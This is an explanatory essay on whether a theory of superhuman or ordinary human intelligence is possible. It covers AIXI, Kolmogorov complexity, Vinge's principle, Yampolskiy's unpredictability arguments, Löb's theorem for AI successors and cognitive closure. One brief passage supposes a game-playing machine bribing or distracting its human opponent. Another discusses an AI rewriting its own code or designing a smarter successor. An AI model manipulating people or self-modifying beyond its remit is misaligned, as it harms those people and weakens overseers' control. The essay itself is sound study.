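# Can there be a theory of superhuman intelligence, and is a theory of ordinary human intelligence easier?

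## What a theory of intelligence would have to explain

A theory of intelligence is a general account of what enables a person, an animal or a machine to cope with many different situations. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several, but none is widely accepted. They also disagree about whether humans could state and use a theory of minds much more intelligent than their own, and whether science must first explain ordinary human intelligence, which ought to be easier.

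A theory of ordinary human intelligence may not be easier than a theory of superhuman intelligence. Human intelligence is familiar, and researchers have billions of examples, many of them willing to take part in experiments. But it is also irregular. Evolution, schooling and accident all shape human minds, which forget, tire and misjudge odds, and no two are alike, so a full account might turn out to be a long list of particulars. Nobody has yet encountered a mind that surpasses people in every area, but theorists might be able to describe one by asking what the best possible mind would do, leaving out the flaws of actual minds. Physicists took a similar approach when they worked out the greatest efficiency any heat engine could reach without describing a particular engine. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026)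 argue that theorists already understand machine intelligence surprisingly well in this limiting case. They also warn that such a theory doesn't explain how to build an intelligent machine, just as thermodynamics doesn't explain how to build a combustion engine.

How much a theory has to cover depends on what "intelligence" means. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reviews six candidate definitions: IQ test scores, complex problem solving, reward maximisation, adaptation to an environment, learning efficiency, and the ability to predict. Chen compares them using a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought that an exact replacement for a vague everyday word can be more or less satisfactory but hardly right or wrong. The replacement should stay close to ordinary use, be exact and simple, and help in stating general laws. When zoologists stopped counting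 whales as fish, they moved away from ordinary use but could state better laws. Carnap also found that people who argued over "probability" often meant different things by it. Some meant the support that evidence gives a hypothesis, and others meant a long-run frequency. The phrase "theory of intelligence" causes similar confusion because it covers at least four separate achievements.

### Specifying, explaining, predicting, building

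A phone's route planner has to pick the route to the station with the shortest travel time. That description of its task is a *specification*, a statement of what counts as the best behaviour, without a workable method for producing it. The specification is complete, but it doesn't tell a lost driver which way to go. Listing every route and comparing them would not help much, because there are too many. A town laid out as a square grid, twenty blocks on a side, has about 138 billion equally short routes from one corner to the opposite one.

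An *explanatory theory* gives the reasons a system succeeds and fails, and supports claims about cases not yet seen. Many route planners use a variant of a procedure that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959. The program starts from the origin and records the quickest known way to each junction. At every step it takes the unfinished junction with the smallest travel time, extends the search along the roads from it, and marks it as finished. Because no road takes less than zero minutes, the program can't later find a quicker way to a finished junction, so when it finishes with the destination it has the quickest route. Someone who understands this can also predict failures. In any town, if the map still shows a demolished bridge, the planner will send drivers to it whenever the quickest route on the map crosses it.

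Prediction is a different skill. A commuter who has used the planner for a year may correctly predict that it will avoid the ring road at five on a Friday, without knowing how it works. The commuter has a *predictive model*, which forecasts what a system will do, whether or not it includes the reason. But the engineer who wrote the code may be unable to predict the next turn without the day's traffic data. And a company can build a planner without much understanding, by copying somebody else's code or training a neural network on millions of recorded journeys.

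The neuroscientist David Marr drew a related distinction in 1982, and many researchers on minds and machines still use it. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) puts his three levels as questions. What problem does the system solve, and what would the ideal solution be? What representations and processes does it use to approximate that solution? How do brain cells or circuits physically implement them? An answer at the first level, which Marr called "computational", is roughly a specification, and explaining a particular mind requires the other levels too. The first level can still be informative on its own. Aerodynamics constrains every bird, so a biologist who understands it knows something about flight before dissecting a wing.

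*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) points out that different procedures can solve the same problem. This lets a theorist describe an ideal mind without knowing how it works inside. For the same reason, even a perfect description of the task that human minds perform would not reveal how they perform it.

For humans, even the task is in dispute. Engineers gave the route planner its goal, but there is no record of anyone giving people one. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) uses language as an example. Noam Chomsky argued that the purpose of language is to structure thought, which would lead a researcher to look for something like syntax trees in the head. Others, including the psychologist Michael Tomasello, hold that its purpose is to communicate, in which case context and the listener matter as well.

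Specifying a problem is therefore an achievement in itself, and sometimes a hard one. Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that perfect chess would be trivial with unlimited computing power, since a machine could search every line of play. Driving a car or surviving in the wild would not be trivial, because those problems are hard even to define exactly. Hutter proposed his theory as an exact definition of intelligence as a whole. Whether it helps anyone build an intelligent machine is a separate matter, and its record so far is modest. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, concede that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and that engineers may build a superintelligent system before theorists have unified the foundations.

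### Which humans, and how far above them

*Human-level intelligence* is the ability to handle the range of situations that a typical person can handle, about as well as that person does. Papers disagree about who counts as typical. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper that sorts AI systems into levels, reviewed nine definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and complained that one of the best known doesn't specify which tasks or which people it refers to. They compare systems with adults who already have the relevant skill. On their scale, a system writes English competently if it does at least as well as half of the adults who are literate and fluent in English. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *A Definition of AGI* (2025)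 uses a "well-educated adult". A system could easily meet the first standard and fail another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats this as the decisive weakness of claims that an AI outperforms humans, because when a claim doesn't specify which humans, its apparent success depends on an unstated choice of comparison group.

*Average human intelligence* means the abilities of the median person, as distinct from those of the best experts. It is easy to confuse this person with a composite of median scores. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and describe a system that scores above the human median on all ten as able to match at least half of the sample. That is correct for each faculty separately, but if the ten scores were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all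 ten. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share is larger, but it must still be less than half. Hardly anyone would resemble a system that scored exactly at the median on every scale, so a theory of that system would not be a theory of real people, whose abilities are uneven.

*Superhuman intelligence* is ability well above the human level, but proposed thresholds differ widely. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects several, including one that reserves "superintelligence" for a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Morris and colleagues require only that a system outperform every human, and they distinguish narrow systems from general ones. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, is superhuman but narrow because it outperforms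 the world's top scientists at this task and does nothing else. A general superhuman system would outperform everyone across nearly all domains.

*From AGI to ASI*, a DeepMind report, gives the most concrete working definitions. It defines AGI as a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Since current models already surpass people in many respects, the report predicts that the first AGI will be superhuman at many things from the start. It defines artificial superintelligence, or ASI, as a system that surpasses large groups of human experts in virtually every domain of human activity. Its example of such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI should reliably do better than this group, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The definition fixes a date for the technology because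 people become more capable as their tools improve, and a group with no limit on its tools could in principle match any ASI by first building one.

This bar compares a system with something like an entire research field, and the system may itself be a collective of millions of running copies. A theory of individual genius, if anybody had one, would therefore not obviously cover it. (Whether a single scale can rank all minds is another open dispute.)

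All these definitions concern what a system can do. Morris and colleagues make that a principle because nobody should have to settle whether a machine thinks as humans do before measuring its abilities. Burnell and colleagues do the same, citing Marr. The rule is sensible for measurement, but it means that a laboratory could build a system that meets every definition above and still have no explanation of why it works.

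### Programs and the length of a description

Theorists define the ideal mind mathematically, using ideas from the theory of computation. A *program* is a finite list of exact instructions that a machine can follow without judgement. In 1936 Alan Turing made this idea precise with an imaginary device now called a Turing machine. It has a finite number of internal states and a tape of symbols as long as it needs. At each step it reads one symbol, and a fixed table determines what it writes there, which way it moves along the tape and which state it enters next.

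An ordinary Turing machine does one job, but Turing showed that a single machine can do the job of any other. This *universal Turing machine* takes a description of another machine as part of its input and imitates it. In the notation of *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), if a program *p* turns *x* into *y*, the universal machine also produces *y* when it receives *x* and *p* together. Everyday computers are universal in this sense, apart from their limited memory, which is why one phone can run a route planner, a calculator and a game.

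Something is *computable* if some program can produce it given enough time and memory, even if that takes longer than the universe has existed. According to *A Short Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity* (2010), nobody can compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. A physical version of this claim is that a Turing machine can simulate every process that finite resources allow. Genewein and colleagues describe it as a widely accepted conjecture with some dissenters, notably the physicist Roger Penrose. If it is true of brains, some program would reproduce the behaviour of any given person, but that program might be so long and tangled that nobody could learn anything from reading it.

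Hence the interest in length. Compare two strings of thirty-two digits:

`01010101010101010101010101010101`

`11010001100101111010011000010110`

The first string is "01" written sixteen times. The second looks like a run of coin tosses, and there may be no better way to describe it than to list its digits. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so the first string has a lower complexity than the second. The difference is small for strings this short but enormous for strings of two million digits. *Algorithmic Complexity for Short Binary Strings Applied to Psychology* (2011) describes the longer version of the first pattern as "a million times 01", which is hardly longer than the description of the short version, while a typical run of two million coin tosses needs a program about two million digits long.

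The digits of π look patternless, yet a short program can generate as many of them as anyone wants, as *Overview of Information Theory, Computer Science Theory, and Stochastic Thermodynamics* (2019) notes. The length of the shortest program for a string also depends on the programming language, but only to a limited extent. A program in one language will run in another if an interpreter is included, and the interpreter's length is the same for every string. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) relies on this to treat the measure as nearly independent of the machine. Genewein and colleagues are more cautious and allow that the choice of machine may matter in practice.

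Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. Suppose a program could calculate it for every string. A programmer could then write a second program, containing the first, that goes through all strings from the shortest upwards and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds some very large number, chosen to be greater than the length of the second program. The second program would then print a string that, by definition, no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist.

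A short program that produces a string proves that the string is simple, but a long search that fails to find one does not prove that none exists. The same caution seems right for minds, if only by analogy. The digits of π look patternless, yet a short program can generate them. Human behaviour also looks patternless in places, so the failure of psychologists to find a compact theory of the mind does not show that there is none. A compact theory would not be enough to explain the mind, however, just as a student can run the program for π without being able to explain why it works.

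### Upward from people, downward from the ideal

Researchers have two broad strategies for reaching a theory of minds above the human level. The upward strategy is to find the principles of human cognition and try to extend them. Its appeal is that the evidence already exists. *A Definition of AGI* treats humans as the only existing example of general intelligence, and tests AI systems for the mental abilities that psychologists distinguish in people. Burnell and colleagues take their ten faculties from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Both projects measure minds rather than explain them. An explanatory version would draw on the same sciences, but it would work only if the principles behind human thought also govern minds unlike ours. Burnell and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, because they think it likely that parts of human cognition are irrelevant to artificial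 systems and that such systems have cognitive processes humans lack. A variant of the strategy extrapolates from today's AI systems instead of from people. Genewein and colleagues see the same risk there, since an artificial superintelligence may be very different from what extrapolation would predict.

The downward strategy, which Hutter calls "top-down", starts with an ideal agent. Researchers ignore limits on computation and define the agent that would do best on average in an unknown environment, the standard example being Hutter's AIXI. They then work out how much of its performance a machine with limited time and memory could keep. A limit found this way applies to every mind that meets the theory's assumptions, human or not, and doesn't depend on how humans happened to evolve. But AIXI is uncomputable, so no brain or computer can be one, and real minds may fall so far below the limit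 that it explains little about them. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the fundamental limits may leave "quite some slack" above what AGI and ASI systems can do in practice, and nobody has measured how much.

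## The argument that a smarter mind cannot be predicted

One well-known reason for doubting that humans could have a theory of superhuman intelligence began as a problem in writing fiction. In 1966 Vernor Vinge, who later taught mathematics and computer science, published "Bookworm, Run!", a short story about a chimpanzee whom surgeons have made as intelligent as a person. He never wrote the natural sequel, about the first human to have the same treatment, but he once sent something similar to John Campbell, the editor of *Analog*. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI safety, reprints Vinge's memory of the reply, which began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

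An author who writes about a genius has to think of everything the genius says and does. Vinge came to believe that this problem extends beyond fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he described science-fiction authors who tried to extrapolate technology carefully and met "an opaque wall across the future". He expected the wall to stand where technology produced minds greater than human ones, because existing models of the world would no longer apply. He also distinguished a faster mind from a better one, and asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. An author can portray a faster mind by spending a month on an answer that the character gives in a second, but extra time doesn't help with a character who has ideas the author would never have.

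Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later turned the difficulty into a general claim called Vinge's principle. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. This is much weaker than Vinge's wall because it covers only exact moves and leaves open what else an observer might know.

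### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Deep Blue was the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. Anyone who could always predict its moves could play as well as it did, by making the move it would make in the same position. Its programmers could not play nearly that well, so they could not have predicted all its moves in their heads. But they knew that it was designed to win, and that it chose moves by searching through possible moves and replies and scoring the positions it reached. They could predict the result of a game better than the moves that would lead to it.

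In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky gave the example of being driven to the airport by a friend in a strange city. The passenger can't predict a single turn but is confident of arriving. Some readers replied that intelligence had nothing to do with this. One pointed to a pinball, which always ends up in the hole at the bottom although nobody can calculate its path. Another pointed to a thermostat set to 20°C. Anyone can predict the temperature of the room, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The thermostat is a good reason to doubt that there is anything mysterious here, since its designers, like the engineer who wrote the route planner, can predict the result without predicting the steps.

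The pinball differs from Deep Blue because somebody who knew the odds of each bounce could calculate where the ball would finish without supposing that the machine had a goal. The Arbital article on uncertainty uses an imaginary player called RandomBlue to show that forecasts of Deep Blue's moves don't work this way.

White has twenty legal moves at the start of a chess game. If Deep Blue is playing White, an amateur who knows nothing about openings can give each move a probability of 5%, and her forecast will be "well calibrated", meaning that things she gives a 5% chance happen 5% of the time. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using the probabilities she has just given for Deep Blue. Her beliefs about the next move are therefore the same for both players, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

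She should also react to surprising moves from Deep Blue and RandomBlue in opposite ways. Suppose that later in the game she no longer gives every move the same 5% chance. She gives a 60% chance to the capture of a knight and a 1% chance to a move that gives up the queen. If Deep Blue gives up its queen, she should worry, because it rated that move above every alternative, including the knight capture, and has probably found something she missed. If RandomBlue gives up its queen, it has picked a bad move at random and she can expect to win sooner.

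Strictly, the same forecasts can't go with opposite expectations. By the rules of probability, her forecasts for single moves, together with her own replies, fix the probability of every complete game. To find her chance of losing, she would multiply the probabilities of the moves in each possible game, then add up the results for the games she loses. The total would be the same for Deep Blue and RandomBlue, so she would have to revise either her forecasts or her expectation of losing. But nobody can do this calculation. If each side had only twenty legal moves at every turn, the number of possible games lasting forty moves a side would have 105 digits. She believes Deep Blue will win because of its record and its purpose, and her forecasts of its moves don't include that information.

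She lacks *logical omniscience*, the ability to see every consequence of what one already believes. The MIRI research agenda *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates this with a box that contains a Rube Goldberg machine. A ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two chutes. Standard probability theory assumes that anyone who knows exactly which machine is in the box also knows which chute the ball will use, but a real person may know every part of the machine and still not know the chute.

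### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has tried to prove that a superintelligence must be unpredictable. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defines unpredictability as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which actions a system will take to reach its goals, even if we know the goals. His proof works by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

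Even if every step is sound, the argument only rules out predicting all of a smarter mind's decisions, so most of them could still be predictable. For example, anybody can work out that an honest superintelligence asked for 17 times 6 will answer 102. Yampolskiy accepts that people may do better than chance, and *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists a later version of his paper with "Accurately Predicting All Actions" in its title. He also quotes two replies to Vinge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected economic rationality to make competing superintelligences partly predictable, and Michael Nielsen proposed using the laws of physics to exclude some futures.

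It seems right that someone who can predict a decision can also make it, because a player who can name a move can play it. But she might not have been able to think of the move herself. A reader of the Arbital article on Vinge's principle asked why someone couldn't work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper. In principle someone could, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person examining one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. She would then know the move but might not understand why it was good.

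Yudkowsky's version of the principle allows for this by specifying prediction "without machine aid", and it seems to need a time limit too. Yampolskiy's proof needs the same restrictions, since otherwise the clerk with the pencil would count as an excellent chess player. With them, the proof is close to true by definition, because it amounts to the claim that no person, working unaided and in reasonable time, can do everything that something more capable than any person can do.

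Explaining a decision is a different task from predicting it, because the person explaining it already knows what it was. A mathematician may be able to check a proof that she could never have found. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a similar example from chess, in which a superintelligent program justifies sacrificing its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in twelve moves. Many people who would not have seen the sacrifice could follow the demonstration. He acknowledges that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than creating it. A general explanation can also be good even when nobody can predict the particular case. Biologists can't predict the exact form of the next organism to evolve, as *Belief in Intelligence* notes, but natural selection still explains a great deal about organisms.

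### Yampolskiy's case for incomprehensibility

Yampolskiy therefore needs separate arguments to show that people could not understand a superintelligence, and he offers several. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. His example is a bank's neural network that uses a hundred facts about each mortgage applicant. An explanation that included all hundred facts and the network's weights would be little more than a copy of the network. An explanation that cited only the two most important facts would be readable but would omit ninety-eight others that contributed to the decision and might have changed it.

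He generalises this by treating explanation as a kind of compression. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the full model and still keep everything relevant. But there are fewer short strings of digits than long ones, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. He concludes that some decisions will have no accurate explanation shorter than the model itself.

The counting is correct, but it shows only that strings of this kind exist, not that any particular decision by an AI corresponds to one. The demand for complete accuracy is a bigger problem, because few scientific explanations would meet it. Physicists explain the pressure of a gas without describing each molecule. Yampolskiy makes a similar point about atoms in his paper on prediction, which also cites the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld. They found that some processes are predictable in a coarser description,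 even though nobody can predict their details without running them step by step. A short account of the mortgage network might likewise be good enough to predict which applicants would succeed if they had less debt. Researchers would have to test that on actual cases.

Yampolskiy's argument also applies to people, who can't explain how they recognise faces. He believes that the limit affects every sufficiently complex intelligence. If he is right, a complete theory of ordinary human intelligence is impossible too, and his argument gives no reason to think it would be easier than a theory of superhuman intelligence.

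Another of his arguments does depend on a gap in intelligence. Adults explaining conception to a five-year-old say that a seed from daddy joins an egg from mummy, and leave out the DNA. Yampolskiy expects the gap between a superintelligence and an adult to be at least as wide. He predicts that people will be unable to understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored so high. However, IQ compares people with one another and doesn't measure how difficult an idea is. On the usual scale, a score of 250 would be ten standard deviations above the average, which indicates how rare such a person would be. Philosophers call a built-in limit on what a mind can grasp *cognitive closure*, and they disagree about whether humans have one.

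Yampolskiy also compares decisions to mathematical conjectures and explanations to proofs. Kurt Gödel showed that some true statements about numbers have no proof within a given formal system, so by this comparison some decisions have no explanation. But Yampolskiy concedes that translating a decision into a mathematical statement need not preserve what the decision was about. If it doesn't, the fact that a statement about numbers is unprovable doesn't show that a decision, such as a bank's refusal of a loan, has no explanation.

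### Where the principle fails

Vinge's principle does not apply to tic-tac-toe. Many people know the best play, and Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that even a perfect player can only draw against them. Nobody can be superhuman at the game, so there are no superhuman moves to predict. A perfect player may still be hard to predict when several moves are equally good, but not because it is more intelligent. This all assumes that the player can only make moves in the game. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* mentions that a machine trying to beat a human at tic-tac-toe in the real world might bribe or distract its opponent.

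Unpredictability also does not prove superior intelligence. A program that is less competent than people overall can still surprise them by searching through options they find hard to think about.

The strongest case for the principle comes from domains whose rules people don't fully know, such as human psychology, where an observer might not recognise a good plan even after seeing it. Arbital compares this to someone in the eleventh century looking at the blueprint of a modern air conditioner, who could not have predicted the machine or explained it. But people in the eleventh century were presumably no less intelligent than we are. They lacked the physics, which somebody could have taught them.

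### Trusting a smarter successor

Some researchers have tried to develop a formal theory of how one agent can reason about a smarter one. They consider an AI that designs its own successor, or rewrites its own code to become more capable. Soares and Fallenstein explain that the AI can't check what the successor would do in every situation, because then it would already know all the successor's actions, and the successor would be no smarter. The AI has to approve the design on general grounds instead, and MIRI's researchers call this kind of reasoning *Vingean reflection*.

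In practice this means proving statements about all of the successor's actions at once. *Vingean reflection*, an article by Yudkowsky, gives the rule that the successor's actions should appear only "inside of quantifiers", which are expressions such as "every" and "some". For example, the parent tries to prove that every action the successor takes will be safe, rather than that the successor will open a certain valve at noon and that this is safe.

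Suppose that the parent acts only when it has proved that an action is safe, and that its successor follows the same rule with the same system of proof. The parent would like to reason that the successor's action will be safe because the successor will act only on a proof that it is safe, and whatever the system proves is true. But the parent can't prove that whatever the system proves is true.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states it compactly, for any system Σ at least as powerful as ordinary arithmetic:

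If Σ ⊢ (Prov(X) → X), then Σ ⊢ X.

The symbol ⊢ means "proves", and Prov(X) means that X has a proof in Σ. In words, if Σ proves that X is true whenever X has a proof, then Σ also proves X. If Σ could prove that everything it proves is true, it would prove that if "0 = 1" has a proof, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem it would then prove that 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent. A consistent system can therefore prove that a statement is true if provable only when it already proves the statement. The parent can trust the successor's proof that an action is safe only if the parent can prove the same thing itself, so it must still check actions one by one.

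The parent could give the successor a weaker proof system, one that the parent can prove sound. But the successor would have to give its own successor a still weaker system, and so on. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor prove theorems but not act on them. This avoids the problem but gives up most of the reason for building a successor.

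The difficulty also arises for agents that do not rewrite themselves. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) examines the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy. These logics usually assume that an agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs, believes that it has those beliefs, and believes everything that the logic proves. For agents that can reason about their own reasoning, these assumptions lead to Löb's theorem. Adding another standard assumption, such as the assumption that whatever an agent knows is true, then produces a contradiction. The paper proposes two alternative logics that avoid this. Soares and Fallenstein also report partial solutions in simplified models, but they warn that many of the same obstacles reappear when agents reason with probabilities.

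The obstacle appears whenever parent and successor use the same system of proof, even if the successor is no smarter. A person who wanted proof that her own reasoning will be sound tomorrow would face it too. People usually trust their reasoning without such proof, because it has mostly worked so far, much as the amateur trusts Deep Blue to win. A theory of smarter minds could rest on the same kind of evidence.

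## Whether human understanding has a ceiling

Under Vinge's principle, people cannot predict a smarter mind's exact moves, but they might still understand how it works, just as Deep Blue's programmers understood a machine that outplayed them. Several philosophers and scientists have argued that some truths are permanently beyond human understanding. The workings of a superhuman mind might be among them, but the main examples these thinkers give come from the study of ordinary human minds.

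### From an evolved brain to unanswerable questions

Both allies and critics have quoted Martin Rees, the British Astronomer Royal, comparing the limits of human understanding to those of a chimpanzee. In *Cosmic man*, a 2010 interview in Prospect, he said that some aspects of reality could be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Human brains evolved to cope with life on the African savannah, and he saw no particular reason why they should be equipped for the deepest levels of reality. When an interviewer asked him in the University of Cambridge's *Aliens, very strange universes and Brexit* what questions electronic "super minds" would ponder, he replied that people can't conceive of that any more than a chimpanzee could.

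Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, criticise this way of thinking, which they find in the linguist Noam Chomsky and the psychologist Steven Pinker, among others. Put together, its premises are roughly these:

- Natural selection produced the human brain, as it produced every other organ.
- Selection favours quick, good-enough solutions to the problems an animal actually faces, and it does not build expensive abilities that the animal has no use for.
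- Our ancestors did not need to understand the universe at large in order to survive and have children.
- Other species have blind spots. No dog will ever understand prime numbers.

Chomsky considers it a truism that humans must have blind spots too. He believes that people have a "science-forming faculty" with a limited reach, and he calls questions within its reach *problems* and those beyond it *mysteries*. Humans could not solve a mystery even in principle. Vlerick and Boudry (2017) explain in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* that a question is not a mystery just because nobody ever has the time or money to answer it. They also exclude the question of what lies outside the visible universe, because the obstacle is our position, which would stop any observer.

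The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) reached a similar conclusion without relying on evolution. He used the term *epistemic boundedness* for the idea that a mind's structure limits the kinds of problem it can solve, and so the kinds of thing it can know. Fodor thought that the structure of any finite mind must put some thoughts out of its reach. If he was right, a superhuman machine would have a ceiling too, though perhaps in a different place. The paper *Epistemic boundedness* (1993) adds that a mind may lack the necessary concepts, be unable to combine the concepts it has, be unable to come up with the right hypothesis, or lack the hardware to do the work. Keeping notes would help more with limited memory than with a lack of ideas.

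The argument from evolution supports the conclusion that humans probably can't understand everything. It doesn't identify which truths are out of reach, so it can't show that a theory of superhuman intelligence is one of them. It can also mislead when applied to a particular case. Boudry and colleagues imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists who visited the earth 40,000 years ago, noted that humans had evolved among medium-sized objects that moved slowly in weak gravity, and concluded that humans would never understand curved space-time. That conclusion was false, even though their observations were correct and the human brain has hardly changed since.

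Some philosophers draw the opposite conclusion from the same history. They argue that because our ancestors survived by understanding their surroundings, we should expect the natural world to be intelligible to us. This argument seems no stronger, since our ancestors didn't need to understand electrons to survive.

### McGinn on consciousness

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn tried to identify a particular truth that humans can't reach. He calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to understanding that theory. Monkeys are presumably closed to the theory of electrons, but electrons still exist. A mind may notice that something needs explaining even if it is closed to the explanation. McGinn imagines a mind whose every idea copies something it has perceived, as David Hume thought human ideas did. It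 could observe that the pressure of a gas in a sealed container rises with its temperature, but it could never explain this by the motion of molecules, because it has never perceived a molecule.

McGinn believes that humans are in this position when they ask how the brain produces consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain is responsible and considers two ways of finding it. Introspection reveals a person's experiences but not how they depend on her brain. Observation reveals the brain as an object in space, made of smaller parts, and no arrangement of parts seems to explain an experience. Scientists do infer things they can't observe, but McGinn holds that they do so by extending what they have observed. They arrived at the concept of a molecule, for instance, by imagining ordinary objects on a smaller scale. He argues that they will only ever need more physical properties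 of the same kind to explain physical observations of the brain, so they will never have a reason to introduce the property that explains consciousness.

McGinn thinks more intelligence would not help people solve the mind-body problem, because "it is not the size of the problem but its type" that defeats them. Descendants with much larger frontal lobes would also fail, he argues, if they still formed their concepts from perception and introspection. He leaves open whether a very different kind of mind could succeed. The problem may be unsolvable only for some kinds of mind, as arithmetic is for armadillos but not humans, but he would not be surprised if no possible mind could solve it.

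The weak point in McGinn's case is his account of how people form concepts. He concedes that mathematical concepts don't seem to come from perception or introspection, and that a mind able to think about brains in a purely mathematical way might find the problem easy. Humans already have mathematics, and physicists have used it to describe quantum states, which resemble nothing anyone has seen. McGinn would have to show that brain scientists could not do something similar. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, goes further, calling the closure thesis an intuition rather than an argument, and says that McGinn admits this.

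Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, a theory of intelligence might not need to explain it. Fodor wrote in *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review for the London Review of Books, that most cognitive scientists think mental processes are rational because they are computations, and that people do understand how a machine can compute, since they build computers. Researchers have made progress on thinking by ignoring consciousness. McGinn answers that what an experience is about can't be separated from what it is like to have it, so a theory of thought that left out consciousness would be incomplete. Fodor was not convinced, and asked whether any explanation is complete. An account of how people solve problems, and of where they go wrong, would be a considerable achievement even if it did not explain consciousness.

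McGinn doesn't claim that intelligence itself is a mystery. He thinks people are good at explaining one another's actions by beliefs and desires, and can partly explain language, even though both subjects are probably more complex than consciousness. According to McGinn, however, Chomsky suggested that people might never understand the causes of human behaviour. A full theory of ordinary human intelligence would have to cover at least some of those causes.

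### Having a theory and grasping it

Boudry and colleagues think that McGinn and Chomsky conflate two kinds of failure. People might be unable to produce a true theory of something, or they might produce one and be unable to grasp it intuitively. People can describe a *tesseract*, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, but perhaps not picture it. A schoolchild can follow a calculation of how many corners and edges it has. Each corner of a cube has three coordinates, which can be either 0 or 1, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 corners. A tesseract has four coordinates and therefore 16 corners. An edge joins two corners that differ in a single coordinate, so four edges meet at every corner. Each edge has two ends, so there are 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges.

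People can also fully understand a false theory. Vlerick and Boudry mention Ptolemy's astronomy, which a student can master although the sun doesn't go round the earth. Feeling that one understands a theory is therefore weak evidence that it is true. Bafflement is also weak evidence that the true theory is beyond human understanding, yet McGinn relies heavily on it. In later work he wrote that when people think about mind and brain, "the head spins in theoretical disarray". Even in his argument about perception, he begins by asking readers to imagine something in the brain that would remove the mystery, and predicts that they will fail.

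Quantum mechanics is the obvious test, because its predictions are extremely accurate and yet physicists often say that nobody understands it. The science writer John Horgan, in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, takes it as a sign that science is already reaching its limits. He argues that physicists accepted the theory because it works, and that it has made reality less comprehensible. A theory of superhuman minds could turn out the same way, with equations that give correct answers but that nobody finds satisfying as an explanation.

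Boudry and colleagues are more hopeful because physicists improve with practice. Beginners have to trust the mathematics, but experts often know what sort of result to expect before calculating it, and can sense that a conclusion is wrong before finding the mistake. Different versions of the mathematics also suggest different analogies. An explanatory theory doesn't require a mental picture. Engineers use quantum mechanics to design lasers, whether or not they can picture a quantum state.

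Arguments for a ceiling usually concern one brain working alone. In *On Fodor's Problem*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers sees no reason to think an unaided individual can do what science can do. Instruments convert ultraviolet light and gravitational waves into signals that people can perceive. Writing adds to memory, and mathematical notation lets people reason about things they can't visualise. No scientist could model the earth's climate in her head, but scientists can model it with equations and computers. They also divide the work. Thousands of physicists helped to discover the Higgs boson, and together they understand every detail of the discovery, though probably none of them does alone. A research community might state and use a theory of superhuman intelligence in the same way, even if no single member could explain all of it.

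Boudry and colleagues think science is more likely to slow down, with each advance taking more effort than the one before, than to stop suddenly. In that case, a theory of superhuman minds could be possible in principle but take too much effort to find.

They also put the burden of proof on the pessimists, who would have to show that no combination of tools, including tools not yet invented, could bring people any closer to an answer. That demand is reasonable for McGinn, who claims that humans will never solve the mind–body problem. It is less reasonable for Rees, who says only that there may be limits, although in a lecture at the University of Oxford he said this may also be true of brains aided by computers. The optimists point to the many questions that people have answered, but this evidence covers only questions that people were able to ask, so it would not reveal a truth that nobody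 could conceive of.

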